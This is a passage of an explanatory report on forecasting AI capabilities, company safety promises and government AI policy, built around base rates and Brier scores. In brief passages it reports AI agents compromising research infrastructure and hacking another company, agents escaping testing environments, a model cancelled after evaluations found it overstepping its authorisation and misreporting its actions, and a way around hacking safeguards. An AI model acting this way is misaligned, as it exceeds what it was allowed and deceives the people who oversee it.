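Companies already publish some of this information. OpenAI's November report covers success rates and where researchers direct their effort. It also includes a survey in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. Anthropic has reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reported that AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Both Anthropic findings appear in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which also quotes Google as saying that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, "to different degrees depending on the task".

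OpenAI's 46% covers two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, while Anthropic's 26% covers research and development work as a whole, so the figures don't show that OpenAI is ahead. If OpenAI's researchers give agents half of their tasks of that length and do the rest themselves, agents complete only 23% of all such tasks unaided.

Even within one company, changes in the overall success rate can be misleading if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose half of the tasks are watching training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half are writing code to serve models, where they succeed 25% of the time. The overall rate is 52%. If researchers notice what agents are good at and assign them more monitoring, so that it makes up 80% of tasks, the overall rate rises to 68%, although no agent has improved. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign.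 This could also bias the rate downward, since OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more ambitious work.

A company that tracks a dozen measures can publish only the ones that make it look best to a particular audience. Investors may like to hear that AI does most of the research, while a company that fears new rules has a reason to understate AI's role.

A company's goals are especially awkward to forecast when the company itself judges whether it has met them. OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded, "according to our measurements". Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A question that resolves on OpenAI's own announcement would mostly test whether forecasters can predict the announcement. A better question would resolve on whether the system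 reaches a specified score on an outside test.

### Will companies keep their safety promises?

The leading companies publish frameworks that describe the tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. A forecaster can ask whether a company will follow its framework or rewrite it. Rewrites are easier to forecast because they happen in public.

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and had reached version 3 by March 2026. Google DeepMind began in May 2024 and had also reached version 3. OpenAI began in December 2023 and issued its second version in April 2025. That makes five major revisions in about 6.6 company-years, or 0.76 a year for each company. If revisions arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is

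1 − e^(−0.76) ≈ 53%

A revision can strengthen or weaken a promise. Suppose one in five weakens something important. That share is a guess, and a careful reading of the old versions could replace it. The three companies together should produce about 2.3 revisions in 2027, of which 0.46 would weaken a promise. The chance of at least one such change is then 1 − e^(−0.46), or 37%. If half of all revisions weaken something important, the chance is 68%. The forecast depends mostly on what counts as weakening, so the question writer should define that first. This count also excludes minor revisions, such as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, though a minor revision can still weaken a promise.

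This rate is relevant to the earlier question of whether a company with a "critical" model will break a safety commitment by the end of 2027, because formally weakening the commitment would count as breaking it. A forecaster who considered only secret violations would probably underestimate the probability.

Whether companies obey the frameworks they have is much harder to judge. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work that it cannot make safe enough, and in 2026 it publicly acted on that promise three times:

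- In July, its agents compromised its research infrastructure in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company whose systems they also hacked. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- In August, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure systems.
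- In September, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The rule of succession is a standard way to turn a short track record into a probability. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three successes in three attempts become four in five, or 80%.

That is probably too generous, because OpenAI is more likely to publicise the promises it keeps. Suppose a company keeps its promise 60% of the time, and the public learns of 90% of the cases where it does but only 20% of the cases where it doesn't. Then 54% of all cases are publicly known successes and 8% are publicly known failures, so the company appears to keep its promise 87% of the time. Three publicly known cases in a row would all be successes about two-thirds of the time. OpenAI's public record is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves when outsiders can't observe it. EconoTimes reports that California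 sued the company in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, and a fair score would have to include the court's findings.

Keeping a promise to slow down may also have less effect than it appears to. In the week after the August restrictions, OpenAI's use of chips for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A forecaster who correctly predicted that OpenAI would restrict Astra would therefore have been wrong to expect a large fall in total training.

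### The GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Outsiders had few signs that OpenAI would cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A forecaster who knew of the plan could reasonably have given a 90% chance of an October launch, a forecast that would have received a Brier score of 0.81.

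Some hints pointed against a launch. OpenAI had tightened its safety standards after the July pause. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in early September for companies to slow down voluntarily. If such hints are twice as likely when a company is about to cancel a launch as when it isn't, the odds of a launch fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%, and the Brier score improves only to 0.67.

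The decisive evidence was inside the company. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and how it reported its own actions. An employee who had seen those results could have forecast better than any outsider, however skilled.

One cancellation doesn't prove that 90% was a bad forecast, but it suggests that forecasters should word their questions carefully. "Will OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of the year?" and "Will OpenAI release a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra by the end of the year?" can have different answers, since a company can fix a model's problems and release the result under another name. A regulator who needs to know when more capable models will arrive should ask the second question.

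### Should governments require companies to report?

Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, argue that governments should consider requiring companies to report standard measures of research automation to government and to independent auditors. In its September report, OpenAI also calls for a legal requirement that AI companies track their progress publicly.

The main argument is that only the companies have the data. If AI could do all AI research, whether progress accelerated would depend partly on the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next one come faster, and if r is below 1, progress gradually slows. Estimates from past data put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If those estimates held and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster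 within about 18 months. The estimates are very uncertain, and improving them requires data on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers.

Chan, Winter and colleagues write that existing rules either cover internal use of AI poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. California, for example, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but two companies could comply with descriptions that can't be compared.

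Cost is a reasonable objection to some of the measures but not to all. A half-hour survey of 1,000 researchers every three months takes 2,000 hours a year, about one employee's working time. Capital's share can be calculated from accounts that companies already keep. Tracking defects in AI-produced work takes far more work, because a company has to label what AI wrote, agree on what counts as a defect and follow each piece for months. Limiting the duty to frontier companies would spare small firms these costs.

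Confidentiality is the more serious objection. The way a company divides its compute can reveal its strategy to competitors. Software that records how researchers spend their time could also intrude on their privacy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals. Totals offer less protection when few companies report. With three companies, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the sum of the other two, and with only two, each can learn the other's exact figure.

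Companies might also report false figures, particularly if a high number could bring new restrictions. Auditors could check accounts and computer logs fairly easily, but they would have more trouble checking surveys and judgements about who really made a decision. A sensible first law would therefore require companies to report capital's share, researcher numbers and the division of compute, and require auditors to check all three. The division of compute would stay confidential. The law should also require confidential reports of subversion incidents, which are harder to define and detect, because a regulator has few other ways to learn about them before they cause harm outside the company.

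## Forecasting what governments will do

A law requiring AI companies to report their research automation would produce no data on the day a parliament passed it. A policy goes through stages, and a forecast question has to say which one it is about:

- *Proposal*: someone with the right to start the process publishes a text.
- *Adoption*: the legislature or agency in charge approves it.
- *Entry into force*: the rules begin to bind people, sometimes in parts over several years.
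- *Enforcement*: an authority investigates, demands something or imposes a penalty.
- *Effect*: companies act differently because of the rule.

Different people control each stage. Legislators decide whether a bill is adopted, but whether it takes effect on time can depend on engineers finishing technical standards, and enforcement depends on staff and political will. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of adoption. If adopted, it has an 80% chance of starting on time. If it does, there is a 50% chance that anyone enforces it within a year, and if someone does, a 50% chance that companies change what they do. The chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%, so an official who took the 50% chance of adoption as the chance of a real change would overestimate it by a factor of five.

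The US government issued the Framework for AI Diffusion and put it into effect, but abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025 to control exports of advanced AI chips and of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. It took effect on 13 January, and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it at some point, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). The withdrawal also had stages, and the department had still not formally rescinded the rule by late October, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025).

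In December 2024, the 13 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* gave an 89% chance that the United States would deny such models to at least some entities. That forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 if issuing the rule counts as a restriction, but 0.79 if the rule also has to be enforced.

"Enforcement" can be just as ambiguous. Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, a small betting market, put the chance of action against a leading AI developer in 2026 at 63%. Its rules count a formal request for information, which is much more common than a fine. The AI Office sent its first such requests in August, so the answer may well be yes, provided that the Office announced one publicly and the recipient makes a model above the threshold.

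### How often bills become law

American states supply most of the data, because they consider hundreds of AI bills a year. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted more than 600 in 2024, of which nearly 100 became law, or about 16%. Rates for narrower groups vary widely:

| Bills | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI bills, 2024 | Over 600 | Nearly 100 | About 16% |
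| State bills on responsible AI governance, to October 2025 | 114 | 44 | 39% |
| State bills on AI companion chatbots, to July 2026 | Over 100 | 14 | Under 14% |
| All Colorado bills on any subject, to August 2026 | 626 | 436 | 70% |
| All Arkansas bills on any subject, to August 2026 | 182 | 176 | 97% |

The governance row comes from *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot row from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), and the last two rows from FiscalNote. Arkansas stands out because its sessions in even years deal mostly with budget bills, which have to pass.

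The counts of laws and bills used to calculate a base rate should come from the same tracker, because mixing sources can make the rate wrong. Brennen counts 159 state AI laws in 2025. Dividing that by the 1,200 bills MultiState counts as introduced that year gives a rate of 13%, but dividing it by the 386 that Denford and colleagues count gives 41%.

Unfinished bills also make passage rates hard to estimate. Of the 114 governance bills, 44 had passed, six had failed and 64 were still active. Dividing 44 by the 50 decided bills gives 88%, which is far too high because most bills that fail sit in committee until the session ends. The 39% rate for all 114 bills is a minimum because some of the 64 could still pass. Many states let bills carry over into a second year, so forecasters can't calculate a fair rate until the full session ends.

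Passage rates vary a lot by type of bill. Denford and colleagues found that 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust had passed, and they suspect that governance bills do better because they set up institutions that few people object to. They also report higher failure rates in richer and better-educated states, but so few failures are on record that a forecaster shouldn't adjust much for this.

None of these rates applies to Congress, where the base rate for broad AI regulation is close to zero. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* required a binding law before 2026 to resolve yes. The crowd forecast was 1% in June 2025 and at the close, and no such law passed.

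### When deadlines slip

Forecasters did well at predicting when the EU would adopt its AI Act. On PhilippSchoenegger's (2021) Metaculus question, the crowd's final estimate was 30 May 2024, nine days after the Act passed. That estimate did not help predict when the Act's rules would start.

| Milestone | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices | February 2025 | Started on time |
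| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Started on time |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Started on time |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control | August 2026 | Now December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Now August 2028 |
| Technical standards for high-risk AI | April 2025 | Late; first one published October 2026 |
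| Public register of high-risk systems | August 2026 | Expected in the second half of 2027 |

Most of these dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Reed Smith confirms that enforcement began in August, and Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports the delay to the register. The rules that started on time could work without technical standards, but the high-risk rules depended on standards that the European standards bodies had twice failed to deliver on schedule. National governments were also late. According to Forkast, by June 2026 only nine of 27 had fully named the authorities that would oversee the Act.

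*The Digital AI Omnibus* (Angene, 2026) recounts that the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 and that talks on 28 April 2026 ended without agreement. Modulos explains that the negotiators had split over which assessment rules should cover AI inside regulated products, not over the delay. A forecaster who didn't know this could easily have misread the failed talks as bad news for the delay. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old rules would have applied.

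Sources disagree on when legislators adopted the delay to key EU AI Act obligations. The European Parliament's timeline says 29 May, but Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) described formal adoption as still to come as of 22 June, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) puts Parliament's vote in June. For a question about adoption by 31 May, an official page would have supported "yes" and law firms would have supported "no". A question about publication in the EU's Official Journal would be safer.

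Will legislators postpone the high-risk rules again, past December 2027? Here is one way to get from a base rate to a probability:

1. *Broad base rate.* Legislators have moved two of the Act's five main start dates. The rule of succession turns that into 3/7, or 43%.
2. *Narrow base rate.* Both of the dates that depended on technical standards moved. The same rule gives 3/4, or 75%.
3. *Starting point.* Neither group is clearly the right one, so take the midpoint of 59%, which is odds of 1.44.
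4. *Adjustment.* The standards bodies have published one standard and have another year to finish more, and a second delay would embarrass everyone who promised that the first would be enough. Suppose these facts are half as likely if a second delay is coming. The odds fall to 0.72, a probability of 42%.

The halving in step 4 is a judgement, and someone who left it out would stay at 59%.

The forecast should change in late March 2027, eight and a half months before the December 2027 deadline. The last proposal for a delay came that far ahead of the deadline it moved. Suppose that a proposal would appear by then 80% of the time if a delay is coming, and 10% of the time if it isn't. Seeing one would raise the probability of a delay from 42% to 85%, and seeing none would lower it to 14%. A company that can put off expensive compliance work until April should probably do so.

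### When will a government restrict a model's release?

The LEAP panel's ninth survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

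Cumulative chances like these are easier to judge as yearly ones. If S is the probability that the event has not happened yet, then

yearly chance = 1 − (S at the end / S at the start)^(1/years)

Between 2028 and 2030, S falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so the yearly chance is 1 − (0.50/0.75)^(1/2) ≈ 18%. Between 2030 and 2034, it is 1 − (0.25/0.50)^(1/4) ≈ 16%. Before 2028, it is about 11% if "by 2028" means by the end of that year and 17% if it means by the beginning. On either reading, the experts gave a restriction before the end of 2026 no more than about a 10% chance.

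Nobody had a base rate, because no such restriction had ever happened. Under a crude rule for such cases, the chance of an event in the next t years, after T years without one, is t/(T + t). T was about 3.5 years, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The rule gives 42% by the end of 2028, 57% by the end of 2030 and 71% by the end of 2034. The experts' forecasts were close to these figures for 2030 and 2034 but well below the figure for 2028.

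Those who expected an early restriction pointed to the enforcement powers that the EU would gain in August 2026. Others expected a late one, arguing that companies would voluntarily hold back dangerous models and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its publication.

Two days after the survey closed, the American Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in hacking. Greenberg Traurig also described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The directive lasted 18 days, until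 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. That decision follows from the question's wording, but it left the question open even though a government had taken two of the world's most capable models off the market.

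The next case was closer. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. OpenAI complied but said it would have preferred a different approach. The administration lifted the limits by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission.

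It is unclear whether that settles the question. The limits applied before the public release, and the government asked for them on security grounds, but OpenAI could in theory have refused the request. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch GPT-5.6 and appears not to have announced a resolution. If it decides on "yes", the median expert's three forecasts score 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06, an average of 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% each time. If it decides on "no", nobody's forecasts can be scored yet.

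Later events make a verdict even harder. The administration now evaluates new models under a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls "de facto" licensing. It had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers. Protect Democracy sued to see the policy and received 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government could already have held back a model without anyone outside knowing. If companies always agree to its requests, there may never be a formal order to count, however much control the government has.

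Three questions would have worked better than one:

- Will a government issue a legally binding order that stops a model's first public release?
- Will a company delay a public release by at least a week after a government asks it to?
- Will a government force a company to withdraw a model it has already released?

The second and third had happened by July 2026. A company planning a launch would care about all three, while a lawyer studying state power might care only about the first.

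### Scoring the platforms' forecasts

Forecasting platforms asked about several of these American policies in advance.

| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Trump broadly keep the Diffusion controls through July 2025? | 66% | Early in the market | No | 0.44 |
| Will the US introduce new, broad AI export controls between May and December 2025? | 55% | 9 May 2025 | No | 0.30 |
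| The same | 10% | December 2025 | No | 0.01 |
| The same | 5% | At closing | No | 0.003 |
| Will Congress pass a binding AI law in 2025? | 1% | June 2025 | No | 0.0001 |
| Will the US restrict Chinese developers' access to American cloud computing before 2025? | 1% | At closing | No | 0.0001 |

The first is Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?*, which had only six traders at the time. The second is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, whose earlier values come from the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The last is will_aldred's (2024) Metaculus question, *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*.

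The forecasts that scored best were the least useful because they came so late. By December 2025, only three weeks remained for a new export rule to appear, so a forecast of 10% took little skill. A chip exporter planning its year in May needed the forecast made then, which gave a 55% chance and scored 0.30. Four days after that forecast, the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Framework and promised a replacement. CSET noted that the department gave no timeline for the replacement, and anyone who had taken the promise as a sign of a new rule that year would have forecast badly.

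Every outcome in the table is also "no", so someone who always predicts that nothing will happen would look accurate. The cloud question shows how that habit can mislead. The forecasters who said "not before 2025" were right, but the policy arrived in a different form 23 months later. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

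If that question were asked every year and the answer were "no" in 2024 and 2025 and "yes" in 2026, a forecaster who said 5% each year would have nearly perfect scores for two years and then score 0.90, for an average of 0.30. One who said 33% each year would score worse in the first two years but have the better average, 0.22. An organiser who compared them after two years could easily trust the wrong one.

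Both the Diffusion Framework and the November rule were *interim final rules*, which an American agency can put into effect without first publishing a proposal for comment. Anyone relying on a proposal to alert them would have had no early warning of either rule.

### Incidents, elections and courts

The chance of a policy change is rarely the same every year. An 18% yearly chance could be the average of a 10% chance in ordinary years and a 50% chance in the one year in five with a serious incident (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18). The difference matters for planning, because if the chance depends on incidents, an official could relax somewhat in quiet years and should act quickly after an incident.

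The events of June 2026 fit the second world better. The GPT-5.6 request came 13 days after the Anthropic directive, and both came from the same alarm in Washington about models that can hack. If restrictions arrived independently, with a steady 18% chance per year, the chance of another within 13 days of the first would be about 0.7%.

The topics of state AI laws can also change abruptly, even when the total changes little. By Brennen's count, the total fell from 121 by 1 July 2025 to 109 by the same date in 2026, but companion-chatbot laws rose from two in all of 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared, and Colorado heavily cut back the one it had passed in 2024. A forecaster who expected 2025's total and mix of topics to repeat would have got the total about right but missed both changes.

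Elections at least come on known dates. In January 2025, the new president revoked the Biden administration's 2023 order requiring developers to report large training runs, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts. Before a close election, a forecaster might give such an order a 95% chance of surviving under one candidate and 15% under the other. The average, 55%, is a fair forecast before the election but will be badly out of date within a day of the result. A regulator should ask for both conditional forecasts and prepare for both outcomes.

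*Courts* can block a policy after it has cleared every other stage, so forecasters need separate questions about them. One example is Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), about whether a judge would block any part of California's law on frontier AI. The Anthropic directive might also have been vulnerable in court. Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department justified a ban on nearly all foreigners by citing a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries. The department withdrew the directive after 18 days, and a ruling would have come too late to matter to Anthropic's customers.

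Forecasters can sometimes predict a sudden move by asking what a government wants and how it could still get it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The State of AI Report reasoned that the White House still wanted to stop those laws and would turn to executive action. Within two months of the prediction, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge the state laws in court. The report gave no probability, so nobody can score the prediction, but its reasoning was better than extending a trend in Senate votes.

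The same reasoning helps forecast whether the United States will place a new safety requirement on AI companies in 2026. In June, a Polymarket contract reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* put the chance of a law at 9%. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which also counts executive orders, stood at 21% in July. The definitions differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that forecasters thought a requirement was at least as likely to come from an executive order as from a law passed by Congress. An advocate would therefore have had reason to track both.

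## Checking how accurate the forecasts have been

A few policy questions, nearly all of which resolved "no", are not enough to judge whether anyone forecasts AI well. Forecasts of AI capabilities have a longer record, and most were too low, some by a wide margin.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and 38 of these had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

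| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
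| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have given a score of 0.25.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts expected faster technical change in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

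Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change quickly, so predicting little change works on most questions but fails on these.

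### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were hardly a sceptical group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Quantity | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
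|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real programming problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
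| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting values for RE-Bench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench include results from OpenAI's o3 or models released around the same time. Some respondents saw reference figures in the survey that did not yet include these results.

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly a factor of two after only a year. Part of the error came from its outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the end-of-2024 total at $6.4 billion. The median forecast assumed 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from $6.4 billion. The old baseline therefore explains roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest arose because the companies'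 revenue grew faster than forecast, by 4.8-fold.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score that forecast.

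People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the survey than people who expected them later. A forecaster's general view of AI seems to be a poor predictor of how accurate her year-ahead AI forecasts will be.

### Todd's review of 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP expert panel, graded his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders overestimated it, slightly.

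Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But the AI Digest group had earlier forecast the end-of-2025 score almost correctly, so one panel's miss doesn't mean the result was unforeseeable.

Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion a year by July. Extending 2025's 4.8-fold growth would also have given too low a figure, about $76 billion a year by the end of July.

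The panel's forecasts of METR's task lengths became outdated even faster. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate the length would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert expected that in 2030. The experts had assumed that progress would slow and then slow further.

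*AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress for which Dean built his compute model, did come close. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that by February 2026 the quantities they measured had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised that to 75%. The 65% figure averages over categories, and averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75% for February, with a median of 84%. At 65%, something the scenario placed two years ahead takes about three years and one month, and at 84% it takes two years and five months. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

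Forecasts of the wider economy were much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Anyone who raised their economic forecasts in proportion to the surprises on benchmarks would have been badly wrong.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians solved one of them in the next 25 years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of this kind by about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading forecasters in the summer of 2026 put the chance of this happening that year at 5%.

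On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. They proved that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts it. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. By early December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). A forecasting question about whether AI would *win* a Millennium Prize would still be open, because nobody has collected the money and OpenAI said it would not seek it.

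The 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90. Someone could have arrived at it from the base rate of one solution in 26 years, or about 4% a year, but that rate was for human mathematicians and provided very little evidence about AI. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster whom the institute interviewed about the question said "It didn't feel harder to forecast" than others.

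This scoring makes the experts on the LEAP panel look more accurate than they were. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, which scores 0.16. But 60% over 15 years is only about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, and the proof came within 12 months. When a question has a distant deadline, a forecast can score well even if it got the timing very wrong.

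### Why calibration is hard to judge

Questions about AI usually share causes, which makes it harder to judge a forecaster's calibration. For example, one better training method can raise revenue as well as scores in mathematics, programming and hacking. If 20 independent events each have a 10% chance, five or more of them will happen only about 4% of the time, so that outcome would suggest that a forecaster who gave each event 10% was badly calibrated. The 4% figure doesn't apply if the events share a cause, because many of them can then happen together even if each forecast of 10% was reasonable.

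Statisticians measure this with the correlation r between outcomes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The average of n outcomes, each with variance v, has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Independent outcomes would give v / n, so n correlated questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or about two. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the formula never rises above 1/r, which is two here even for a thousand questions. Under a standard model of correlated events, the beta-binomial, five or more of the 20 would happen about 15% of the time, which is unremarkable.

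The four AI results from the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they were as closely linked as those probabilities allow, the chance would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The actual figure is somewhere in between, but nobody asked the superforecasters for a joint forecast, so we can't tell how surprised they should have been.

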